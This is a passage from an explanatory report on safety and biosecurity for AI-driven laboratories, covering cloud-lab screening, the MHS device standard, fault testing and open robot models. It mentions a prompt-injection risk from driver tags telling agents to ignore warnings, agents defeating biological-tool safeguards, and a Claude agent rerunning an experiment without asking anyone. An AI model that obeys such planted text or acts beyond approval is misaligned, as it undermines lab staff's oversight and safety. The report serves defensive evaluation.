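Much of this reassurance depends on these laboratories being inconvenient to use, and providers are trying to make them easier. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched a service that gives researchers access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser. A scientist submits a protocol in ordinary language, and an agent immediately estimates whether the equipment can run it and at what price. A provider that automates this estimate still has to decide whether the protocol should be run. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects that agents able to coordinate whole biological workflows could lower the barriers further as cloud laboratories become more accessible, but nobody has measured this effect.

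### Turner's argument about AutoDNA

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) applies the distinction to AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory whose agents write and run DNA experiments. AutoDNA tests its generated code in a simulation before the instruments execute it. The simulation may catch a missing step, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the experiment should take place. Turner quotes James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the AutoDNA paper and considers it a key safeguard to screen experiments before they run.

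Turner worries that the person who requests an experiment no longer needs the expertise to run it, because the system's builders have already supplied that expertise. This lets more people do useful research but also makes risky work easier to do.

Turner also describes the AutoDNA paper's limits. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. The paper neither establishes that novices can do dangerous biological work nor measures how much the system would help them.

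AutoDNA's simulation therefore can't serve as a biosecurity check, however capable the system is. How urgently such a laboratory needs a biosecurity check depends on how much it would help someone trying to misuse it, which is unknown. Researchers could estimate this by giving half of a group of beginners an automated laboratory and the other half a normal bench, then comparing how many complete a harmless task, such as copying a piece of ordinary DNA. They would also have to record what the technicians did, or they would credit the agents with the technicians' skill.

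The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects in *Nature*'s news report on AutoDNA (quoted by Turner) that users set up an operation and are then no longer involved. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. Pausing an experiment for biosecurity reasons requires the same planned safe stops as pausing it for any other reason.

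Turner wants evaluations to cover the complete system, including whether its screening detects and correctly classifies prohibited experiments before they run. A laboratory can test part of this harmlessly by adding the purple ink to its list of prohibited products. Testers then request it from several accounts, sometimes directly and sometimes as part of a longer protocol. The test shows whether the software flags the request, whether a reviewer responds, and whether any equipment moves first. It doesn't show whether the list includes everything dangerous.

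### Which safeguards exist, and who can apply them

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Cloud laboratories, and suppliers of DNA and chemicals | Who is asking, and for which organisation |
| Order screening | Companies that make DNA, makers of DNA synthesisers, chemical suppliers | One sequence or material |
| Workflow review | The laboratory that will run the experiment | All the steps and what they produce together |
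| Human approval | A biosafety officer or committee | Requests that software has flagged |
| Logs | The laboratory, and investigators afterwards | What happened, and who authorised it |
| Export licensing | Governments | Goods, data and services that cross a border |

Identifying customers would help with the forger, who has no connection to the concert hall or its supplier. In biology, it is harder to tell customers apart. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some cloud laboratories screen the experiments they receive, but question how far providers can reasonably verify customers. It is unclear how well a provider could confirm that someone belongs to the university they name. If the work involves no listed pathogen, toxin or precursor, there are few warning signs. Brockmann and colleagues expect identity checks to hinder small groups more than states. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous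 Science* reports a proposal for cloud laboratories to form a security consortium, modelled on the one run by gene synthesis companies. Its members could agree on common checks, so that a customer refused by one laboratory would face the same questions at the next.

Order screening has the best evidence. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with sequences of concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a test in which Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to create variants of proteins of concern. Existing screening software did not detect them reliably. The team disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised screening methods then detected substantially more. The other safeguards mostly lack this kind of before-and-after measurement. A screening result applies to one version of the software and the design tools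 of its time, so a laboratory should ask when its supplier last updated and tested the system.

DNA companies can screen only the orders they receive. The review therefore recommends that benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, have built-in tamper-resistant screening, user authorisation, audit records and regular updates. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if other equipment remains unregulated. It says a 2023 US executive order and a 2026 Senate bill mandated strict screening, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a bill imposes no duties until it becomes law.

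Workflow review examines a protocol's steps together. "Dispense red dye" and "dispense blue dye" are both ordinary commands, and the purple product is apparent only from the whole protocol. Gault, who built a prototype at a hackathon, argues that a digital protocol already contains enough structure for software to trace where each material comes from and where it goes. The prototype lists which rule a protocol has triggered and why. A language model can add comments, but it can't silently overrule the fixed rules.

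*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* proposes a similar extension to its VERID system. The software would track the composition of each sample, recognise when a protocol makes new DNA or RNA, and send the sequence to a screening tool. The experiments dealt with operational safety errors in volume and geometry, so they provide no evidence about the proposed extension.

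*BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens an agent's biological design before any laboratory receives it and issues a "passport" if the design passes. Its developers published results from a benchmark and from deliberate attempts to defeat the software. They make no claim about whether other software translated the request into the right plan, or about what a laboratory does after a passport is issued. The laboratory therefore needs its own check that the experiment it is about to run is the one that passed. The trapped-ion team's token, which was valid only for the exact contents of one call, is a good model for that check.

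In the RAND study *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards meant to stop biological design tools from assisting AI agents were ineffective against current agents. Anyone who downloads open software may also be able to remove its checks. These weaknesses are a good reason to put at least one check outside the design software, with whoever controls the physical equipment or materials needed to turn a design into a sample.

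Human approval is the usual answer for cases that software can't settle, and the number of false alarms determines whether it is practical. As an invented example, suppose a cloud laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, one of them harmful, and its software flags 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive about 200 harmless requests and, most likely, the harmful one. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 100 hours a year, which is manageable for a laboratory. If the software flagged 20% of harmless requests, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them closely. A provider would need its own figures before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

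Automated laboratories keep unusually complete logs because software records every action and all the data. Brockmann and colleagues note that investigators could use these records as evidence. However, a log can't stop the experiment it records, and it may not be enough for a conviction. In many states, prosecutors have to prove that an exporter intended to break the export rules, and a list of pipetting steps is weak evidence of intent. Investigators have more evidence to use if reviewers also record the stated purpose of each experiment and the reason for approving it.

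Export licensing fits cloud laboratories poorly. The Australia Group, in which 43 participants coordinate their export controls, lists pathogens, toxins, chemical precursors and equipment. These lists work best when a physical item crosses a border, but with cloud laboratories, often only data crosses. Governments also disagree about whether access to software through a website counts as an export. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that governments write guidance for cloud laboratories and contact these laboratories directly, since many new companies have little experience with export rules.

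### When an intruder gives the commands

Misuse can also come from someone who isn't authorized to use the laboratory. Lab Manager's *Laboratory Automation Meets Cybersecurity* explains that manufacturers designed much laboratory control equipment for reliability, not for modern encryption. A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a British pathology network, did not require a robot arm, but it cost about $41.5 million and disrupted more than 10,000 health appointments.

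Access rights limit what each account can do. In the example cell, the scientist's account could send requests, the agent's account could issue the 20 commands, and only the barcode scanner could record a clean waste container. An engineer would have to stand at the cell to change a safety setting. Network separation keeps the arm and liquid handler off the office network, with one monitored connection for approved commands. According to *Safe-SDL*, Emerald Cloud Lab authenticates its users, encrypts its connections and checks commands against authorised experiment definitions. The emergency stop is exempt from access control because anyone near the arm must be able to press it.

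Analysts add security failures to a hazard analysis as further causes of the same unsafe control actions. For example, the entry "the agent sends bleach to a container that holds acid" stays in the table, with two added causes: someone else sent the command, or someone altered the record of what the container holds. The World Health Organization's laboratory biosecurity guidance similarly includes cybersecurity incidents and deliberate events among its types of incident.

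The probabilities need more care than the list of causes, because the earlier estimate of injuries assumed that the other safeguards miss one unsafe command in a hundred. That may be reasonable for accidental errors, but an intruder who can edit the container record can make R1 miss every time. The analyst should identify which safeguards one stolen password would disable and count them all as failing together. Separate waste containers with connectors that don't fit each other would still work if the password were stolen, as would a door switch wired directly to the motors.

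Staff also need to report failed attempts. *DLS Secure Labs*, from the US public health agency CDC, includes near misses among the biosecurity events that laboratories should recognise and report, because they can reveal a pattern. One refused command at night may be a typing error, but ten refused attempts to edit the container record are a reason to bring the cell to a safe state and then disconnect it from the network.

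## What should be tested and published before a robot-control interface or model is released openly?

Once a developer openly releases a robot-control interface or model, strangers will connect it to arms and heaters the developer has never seen. Unlike the people who run a robot cell, the developer can't disconnect this equipment when something looks wrong.

How much a developer can fix after release depends on whether it published a specification, driver code or model weights. A specification sets out how devices and programs exchange commands. Driver code is working software for particular devices. Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer.

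| Released openly | What the developer can do about an error | What the developer can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Publish a new version | Instruments that makers built to the old version |
| Driver code | Publish a fix and mark the old version as withdrawn | Laboratories that don't install the fix |
| Model weights | Publish a better model | Every downloaded copy, including copies that users have retrained |

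Suppose a specification allows a centrifuge speed without a unit. An agent sends 3,000 as revolutions per minute, but the driver processes it as 3,000 times gravity. A rotor with a radius of 10 cm then turns at about 5,200 revolutions per minute and exerts three times the intended force. The developer can release a new version that requires units within a day, but each driver built to the old version stays wrong until its maker updates it.

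Driver code is easier to repair, but the most careful laboratories may be the last to install a fix, because a laboratory that froze its scripts and tested them with one driver version has to repeat some of those tests after an update.

Model weights are the hardest thing to correct after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model, suspend an account or read the logs after an accident. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and users can retrain that copy until it stops refusing requests. One advantage of open weights for safety evidence is that a laboratory can indefinitely keep the exact version it tested.

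### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), the specification used in QuEra's laser pilot, is one interface moving toward open release. Anthropic opened it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026 as a research preview. Writing in Fortune, Forlini (2026) describes it as the company's first move into physical AI.

The project began with Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. According to noze, one microscope there needed seven programs from different vendors, which researchers had to start in a fixed order. MHS grew from Janelia researcher Arco Bast's idea of keeping the state of all devices in one shared table that any program can read. Adding a camera to the microscope used to take days and now takes minutes.

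Anthropic builds MHS around a standard driver with a few basic commands, which it calls primitives. The `read` command gets a value from a device, and `write` sets one. In the example cell, an agent would read the heater's temperature or write a new target for it. Each driver also makes its device visible on the network in a common format so that agents can find it.

The driver contains tags, which are plain-language notes on facts the code may not show, such as the weight of an arm. A user writes them directly or answers an agent's interview questions about the equipment. From the tags, the driver automatically generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

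An agent can then control the device through a command line, a code file, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to software. A code file can chain commands for several devices and run them faster than the model could reply. MHS works with any model, and with any device that has a programming interface.

The driver must enforce the limits listed in the reference file, since an agent could read that the heater's limit is 95 °C and still request 110 °C. It has to enforce them on all three routes, because a check only in the MCP connection would not apply to a code file.

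It would be safer for a person to enter each safety limit in the file as a number with a unit, and to use tags only for advice. If a technician writes "keep the arm slow when it carries liquid" in a tag, a person or a program has to convert it to a number. LabGuard's best translator reproduced the exact condition for fewer than a quarter of the rules from an unfamiliar source. Tags are also a security problem because the agent reads them as text, so someone who shares a driver could include a tag that tells agents to ignore a warning.

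Even `read` may not be harmless, because some reads move equipment. To measure absorbance, for example, a plate reader has to open its drawer, take in the plate and move it under a lamp. A specification should state which reads cause movement. Otherwise a laboratory might give a visitor's agent read-only access, believing that nothing can move.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes a vendor who uses an MHS file to limit an arm's speeds and angles, and argues that in Europe, anyone who writes such a file may have written a regulated safety component. That is plausible if the laboratory depends on the file to protect someone. If the arm's own safety controller enforces the same speed limit, the file only keeps the agent from triggering that limit. TNW also connects the file to the Machinery Regulation's rules on AI-based safety functions, but a fixed speed limit involves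 no machine learning, even when a language model has to obey it. The ordinary rules for safety software seem a better fit.

Anthropic promises to use the preview to build more safety evaluations with its partners. When it opens the standard, it will publish findings from the preview as part of its guidance on safe use. It is also developing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reported that Anthropic had announced no firm release date, no public schema, and no governance model setting out who may change the standard. On 29 August, noze found no official code repository, text, licence, conformance suite or written security model for the standard.

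Findings published on the same day as the standard come too late to change it. Outsiders would need them some months earlier, along with a draft of the standard. Anthropic also did not specify any tests in its announcement, so it could later choose which results to include. It could rule out selective reporting by listing the planned tests in advance and publishing every result, including failures.

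### SiLA 2 and OPC UA

Laboratories can already connect their instruments without MHS, using SiLA 2 or OPC UA. SiLA 2 has existed since 2018 and comes from a consortium that develops standards for laboratory automation. Its definitions are public, and noze lists implementations in five programming languages. OPC UA, which the OPC Foundation first published in 2008, does a similar job for industrial machines. Programmers were still updating open-source code for both in August 2026.

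In SiLA 2, the maker describes an instrument as a set of features with named commands and properties. The description can give a number's unit and permitted range, so a program can reject an out-of-range heater setting, such as 110 °C, before sending it. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, which relays a report in *Nature*, says the difference between SiLA and MHS is the connection to AI agents. According to noze, SiLA 2 descriptions let two machines communicate, whereas MHS descriptions are meant for a language model to read and include the physical constraints and safety limits.

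Openness has allowed outsiders to test these standards. In 2018, the security company Kaspersky reported 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the OPC Foundation's own products, which the Foundation then fixed. But by then, the standard was ten years old and many companies had already built it into their equipment.

The OPC Foundation also supplies a compliance test tool and certifies products that pass. These tests show that a device exchanges messages correctly. A certified liquid handler would still carry out a correctly formatted command to dispense bleach into acid, so neither standard's long record is evidence that agents can control devices safely.

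MHS also differs in who controls future changes. A consortium maintains SiLA 2, and a foundation with many member companies maintains OPC UA. MHS belongs for now to one company, which also sells a model for it.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

According to noze, the only published evidence on safe behaviour with MHS comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Mint reports that the computational biologist Jose Lugo-Martinez and his doctoral student Sina Barazandeh tried MHS there. Their equipment resembles the example cell: a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and cameras, spread across three computers.

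None of the instruments was easy to connect, but writing the drivers and a layer to coordinate them took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation. The arm is controlled through job files that a scheduler finds in a folder, and the liquid handler accepts only an old style of Windows scripting. The plate reader has no programming interface, only a program with on-screen buttons. Anthropic says that MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, so the team's driver for the plate reader presumably operates those buttons. If an update to the vendor's program moved a button, such a driver might press the wrong one.

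An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then ran dose-response experiments, which measure how a substance's effect changes with its concentration, about three times faster than before. In the first run, the highest concentration (200 micrograms per millilitre) saturated the measurement and the curve fitted poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result without asking anyone.

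For the safety test, the team created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

Six successes out of six are weak evidence, even on generous assumptions. Suppose the faults were independent random draws from all the faults that could occur, and the system blocks a share *p* of them. The probability of six blocks in a row is p⁶. The lowest *p* that gives this result at least a 5% chance is

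p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

The 95% lower bound is therefore 61%, and the system could be missing nearly four faults in ten. (The shortcut 3/n would give a bound of 50%, because it is too rough for such a small number.)

The team didn't choose the faults at random, so the result does not support even 61%. People tend to test the faults they have thought of, which are also the ones they have written checks for. RABIT, for example, caught every violation that its developers planned, but at first it caught only half of the bugs that a colleague introduced.

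All six faults also existed before the start, when a status query or a camera image could reveal them. Each has a harder version that appears later or gives a false signal:

| Fault in the test | Harder version |
|---|---|
| Missing plate | Someone removes the plate after the check |
| Rotated plate | The plate sits 3 mm to one side, or still has its lid on |
| Busy reader | The reader reports that it is ready, but its drawer is stuck |
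| Disconnected camera | The camera keeps sending an old image |
| Unreachable device | The device stops replying halfway through a movement |
| Active emergency stop | Someone releases the stop while an old command is still waiting |

A driver that keeps an interrupted command after an emergency stop could injure somebody. If a technician presses the stop, clears a jam, and releases the stop with one hand still near the gripper, the arm may start moving at once.

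Knowing which part of the system blocked each fault would also help. A properly wired emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so the arm could not have moved, whatever the driver or the agent did. The rotated-plate result holds for any model if the driver detected the rotation, but only for that version of Claude if Claude noticed it in a camera image. Neither noze nor Digital Trends separates these cases or reports how often the system blocked runs without a fault, which matters because a system that blocked every run would also score six out of six.

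The choice of faults was still sensible, because the missing and rotated plates test for misplaced labware. Automata (2026), a company adding MHS to its laboratory automation software, says that roughly 80% of the errors involving its robotic arm come from labware in the wrong place.

### Open robot models and the ASIMOV benchmark

Unlike MHS, which passes commands on, an open robot model produces them. The two will soon be used together on inexpensive arms, because the AI company Hugging Face is adding MHS to LeRobot, its open robotics library.

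Several developers have released the weights of vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA from a Stanford-led group in 2024, and π0 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1 from Nvidia in 2025. The papers that introduced these models mainly report how often a robot completed its task, which gives little idea of how hard it pressed, what else it touched or how often a person had to stop it. Physical Intelligence cautioned that π0 might not work on other people's robots, but this warning did not address the risk of injury.

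Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, the best-known safety benchmark for robot models, in March 2025 along with Gemini Robotics, a robot model whose weights it did not release. Sermanet and colleagues built the benchmark partly from hospital injury records and images of real scenes. A model has to judge whether an action is acceptable in a given situation. The best result, 84.3% agreement with people's judgments, came from a model given a "constitution", a list of rules generated from the data. A second version, published in September 2025, added videos and physical constraints, such as the weight a robot can carry.

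An agreement rate of 84.3% means about one disagreement in six. As with LABSHIELD, the rate can't be converted into an accident rate. ASIMOV's questions need answers in words, so it suits a model that plans a robot's steps but can't test one that outputs only gripper displacements.

The developer of such a model would have to publish the highest speed and contact force measured, along with the number of unintended contacts and human interventions per hour of operation. These figures apply only to the arm tested. At half a metre per second, an arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg carries about 0.4 joules of energy, while one with 15 kg carries about 1.9 joules. The same model could control both, so a laboratory with the heavier arm can't rely on measurements from the lighter one.

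Testing whether a model chooses the right object matters as much as testing how much force the robot applies. In the simulated weighing task described earlier, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, later versions of two of these models, picked the right weight no more often than chance. That result is more useful to a laboratory that keeps acid and bleach in similar bottles than a list of tasks the models completed.

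### What an evaluation should contain

An evaluation before open release should have eight parts. The table shows which of them existed for MHS at the end of August 2026 and which exist for comparable systems.

| Part | MHS | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Partial: limits for each device | Partial: methods such as the one in *Safe-SDL* |
| Conformance suite | Missing | Existing for OPC UA, but only for communication |
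| Fault catalogue | Partial: six faults | Partial: RABIT's 16 bugs and EAST's eight kinds of fault |
| Repeated trials with intervals | Partial: 700 trials of one frozen laser script | Partial: repeated trials, often without intervals |
| Tests across several models | Missing | Partial: LABSHIELD, in which no robot moved |
| Independent replication | Missing | Partial: outside tests of open robot models |
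| Incident reporting | Missing | Partial: general schemes for injuries and biosecurity |
| Duties of integrators | Partial: general law and standards | Existing for robot applications, in ISO 10218-2 |

The operating domain has to cover the whole cell. In the example cell, one reference file could limit the heater to 95 °C and another could list the volumes the liquid handler can pump. Neither file would include the reaction between acid and bleach, because it is not a property of either device. MHS needs another file for the cell that lists its liquids, containers and forbidden combinations. The developer should also state the conditions it has tested, such as water-based liquids, plates with lids and one arm behind a locked door. A laboratory that works with ethanol would then see that the developer has not tested its case.

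A conformance suite makes the same demands on every driver. For the heater, it might include these tests:

- Write 95 °C, which the driver should accept, and 96 °C, which it should reject. Repeat both on all three control routes.
- Write 90 without a unit. The driver should reject it.
- Have two agents write different temperatures at the same moment. The driver should follow one and tell the other that its command failed.
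- Disconnect the temperature sensor and read the temperature. The driver should report a fault and not the last value it received.
- Cut the network connection during heating. The heater should reach a safe state within a stated time.
- Try to change the 95 °C limit from the agent's account.

No language model takes part in these tests, so they are cheap enough to run on every new version of a driver.

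A fault catalogue should record how common and how serious each fault is, because an average can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose that 80% of an arm's errors come from misplaced labware, as at Automata, and that a driver blocks 99% of those but only half of the rest. The overall blocking rate is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892

or about 89%. That looks respectable, but the half-blocked group could include a gripper that drops acid. A developer should therefore publish a result for each type of fault. It should also keep some faults secret until the test, as an outside tester would, so that programmers can't write a check for each entry in the list.

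Repeated trials show whether a result was luck. PNNL, the laboratory behind AutoLabs, ran each of the system's 20 configurations ten times, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. The physical robot, however, fully carried out only two of the five experiments. Ten successes in ten trials give a lower bound of 74% on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, showing that a system blocks one type of fault at least 95% of the time requires 59 blocks in a row, and showing 99% requires 299. Repeating each of Carnegie Mellon's six faults 59 times would mean 354 trials. At five minutes each, the cell could finish them in about 30 hours, which is too little time to justify testing each fault only once. These trials would not show whether the cell blocks any other type of fault.

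eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* describes Anthropic's aim for MHS as a general layer of infrastructure and not a feature of Claude. Tests with Claude alone are then too narrow. During the QuEra pilot, Claude often waited for a person's approval before actions that it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night as a result. A smaller or retrained model might not wait. The developer should repeat the agent tests with at least one weaker model and one open model. It should also use a program that sends random commands, because the limits in a driver have to hold against that too. One thing to record is what each model does after a rejection. It may report the problem, try the same command again or look for another route.

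Replication matters because trials in the same laboratory share its equipment, its lighting and its staff's habits. Statisticians estimate the effect with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number in each laboratory, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same laboratory. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 trials in one laboratory are worth only about 10 independent ones. The same 300 trials spread over ten laboratories are worth about 77. The preview already includes enough laboratories for this, if Anthropic asks them all to run the same tests. For the replication to be independent, some testers should also have no stake in the launch, and they should be free to publish a bad result.

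Incident reports can reveal hazards that no catalogue lists, but the number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many commands were run. Forty near misses are much more alarming in 10,000 commands than in two million. A driver could count its commands automatically, and the laboratory could include the total in each report. An open standard also needs someone to receive the reports and warn other users. A laboratory that discovers that releasing the emergency stop restarts the arm should be able to reach everyone who has the same driver.

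Law and standards set duties for integrators, but many future users won't know that these duties apply to them. Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in less than a week, including an arm he built with LeRobot. In Europe, a laboratory that sets up a lasting cell this way may legally become its manufacturer. When noze checked, LeRobot's public code page had 27,041 stars, a rough sign of interest, while the pages for the SiLA 2 and OPC UA projects had between ten and twenty. An open release could therefore reach far more hobbyists than trained integrators. The documentation should tell users, before the first command, to fit an emergency stop that works without the software, measure how far the arm travels after a stop, and analyse the liquids together.

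### For and against releasing early

People already connect language models to equipment without a standard. Anthropic notes that many developers use Claude Code, its programming tool, to work with individual devices. If MHS stays closed, they will keep improvising, and a driver written in an afternoon may have no limits at all. noze found several GitHub projects started in response to the announcement, and one project's developers describe it as a stopgap until the real specification arrives. A long delay could leave laboratories with a dozen incompatible imitations.

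Shared drivers also get more testing. Suppose a driver has a bug that any one laboratory has a 10% chance of noticing in a year. A laboratory that wrote its own driver will probably have the bug for several years. If 100 laboratories share the driver, the chance that at least one of them notices the bug within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But all 100 have the bug until then, and the others benefit only if the first laboratory to notice it reports it.

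Outside researchers can't properly test a specification they can't read, which is another reason to publish early. Tecan, Universal Robots and other manufacturers are adding or planning support for MHS, and their customers will also have to judge it without seeing the specification.

The main argument for delay is that a developer can't take back an open release. Anthropic can ask every preview participant to stop using a faulty driver, but it won't have a list of users after an open release. Any error in the specification would also be in other companies' products, some of which laboratories will use for a decade. The evidence so far is thin for an interface that moves arms, since it consists of six faults that the testers chose themselves. Anthropic says that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning still needs expert oversight, which many people who download an open standard won't have.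 The Genentech pilot supports the need for oversight, since Claude responded to bubbles in a way that produced more of them.

Delaying a release prevents less misuse than it may seem to, because someone with bad intentions can also improvise a driver. Suppliers and laboratories must remain responsible for screening orders and workflows whether or not the release is delayed.

The benefits of early testing come mostly from publishing the specification and the tests, which can't move an arm by themselves. Most of the danger comes from finished drivers, which can move one, and from model weights, which nobody can recall after release. A developer could publish the draft specification and conformance suite immediately and invite people to find gaps in them. Drivers for cameras and thermometers could follow, since a wrong reading moves nothing until an agent acts on it. Drivers that send commands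 to heaters, pumps and arms would wait until they had passed the suite, including the harder faults, in several laboratories. Weights would come last, after trials on each type of arm the developer lists as supported.
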